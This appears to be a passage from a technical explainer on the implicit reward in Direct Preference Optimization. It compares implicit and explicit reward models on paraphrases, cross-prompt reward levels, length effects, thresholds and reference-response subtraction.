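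In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing with it. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed most of the implicit models' preferences on paraphrases in the wrong direction.

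*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, from 2025, argues for a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because the same network has to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. On new graphs, the implicit models told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the explicit models, but the implicit models never wrote a valid route.

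This is possible because r̂ measures a change in probability, so a response can have a high implicit reward even if the model will almost never produce it. At β = 0.1, a response that becomes 22,000 times as likely gains 1 point. If the reference policy would write that response once in 10²⁰ attempts, the trained policy would still write it only about once in 5 × 10¹⁵.

*Empirical Studies* also argues that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make DPO inefficient. It proposes removing the log-softmax, which turns the network's raw token scores into log-probabilities, and reports that this improves the implicit reward model. But the change would make the reward levels less meaningful. Raw scores don't have to sum to anything, so a network could add the same amount to the scores of every possible first token and raise the rewards of all responses to that prompt together. This would bring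 back the per-prompt offset that normalisation had removed.

Explicit rewards also do better in comparisons of finished models, but these comparisons are harder to interpret. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for the explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The two models differ in training data and starting model, so the type of reward may account for only part of the difference. *RMGAP* also leaves β out of the implicit reward, which changes the gaps between rewards but not the rankings.

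### The missing test across prompts

Accuracy on same-prompt pairs can't test levels, because per-prompt offsets don't affect it.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that this matters in practice. They trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. One version learned the mean of the four ratings and the differences between them, while the other learned only the differences. On new prompts, the differences-only version ranked 76.1% of same-prompt pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the other. But when each version picked the top 30% of responses from the whole pool, the differences-only version's picks had an average rating 0.12 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4.

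In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested levels more directly. They collected 948 chatbot responses and used a language model to judge from the conversation whether the user was satisfied. They then measured how often a satisfying response scored higher than an unsatisfying one, where the two could come from different conversations. Their own model, trained on satisfaction labels for single responses, clearly beat conventional reward models. They attribute the difference to the conventional models' training on preference pairs, which they say leaves the overall scale poorly calibrated.

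A limited search found no test of this kind for DPO's implicit reward. Neither Peng and colleagues' baselines nor the 21 scorers that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined include that reward. A researcher could easily run the test by scoring a pool of rated responses with r̂, keeping the top 30%, and comparing their ratings with those of a random selection. In theory, r̂ should favour prompts that the reference policy handled badly, but displacement and misspecification make the result hard to predict.

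### Thresholds, averages and filters

Until someone runs that test, a threshold on r̂ is risky. For example, a filter might keep only responses with an implicit reward above 0. In the first table, under the policy that makes C more likely, the filter would keep C, which nobody rated, and drop A and B, even though raters preferred B. Under the policy that makes C less likely, it would keep only B. The training data can't show which result is right.

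Length is also a problem because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of ordinary text by 0.02 per token, regardless of quality. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward falls by 0.1 for a 50-token answer and by 1 for a 500-token answer. A fixed reward threshold would then reject more of the long answers.

Averages have the same weakness. If the average implicit reward of preferred responses falls during training, the model may be getting worse, or probability may be moving to better responses outside the dataset. Developers can detect displacement by tracking this average alongside the average gap between preferred and rejected responses, but they have to read the model's new outputs to see where the probability went.

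*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes filtering training pairs by the gap between their two responses' implicit rewards, which avoids comparing reward levels across prompts. The gaps can still be wrong because of misspecification or sensitivity to wording.

Subtracting a reference response's implicit reward removes any shift that both responses share. With A as the reference response, B scores 1 under all three trained policies in the first table, however far both rewards have fallen. C scores 0.66, 2.38 or −0.39 depending on the policy, because no comparison determined its gap from A. The subtraction therefore recovers the gaps that raters' comparisons determined. Other gaps depend on how well the network generalises, and the paraphrase experiment shows that it can generalise badly.

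The choice of reference response also matters. A reference of similar length cancels most of the per-token drift, but subtracting a 50-token refusal from a 500-token answer would leave 0.9 of the 1-point loss. No choice of reference response corrects the errors of a misspecified model. In the three-response example, measuring the best response against the third gives a difference of −1, but the true difference is 2.
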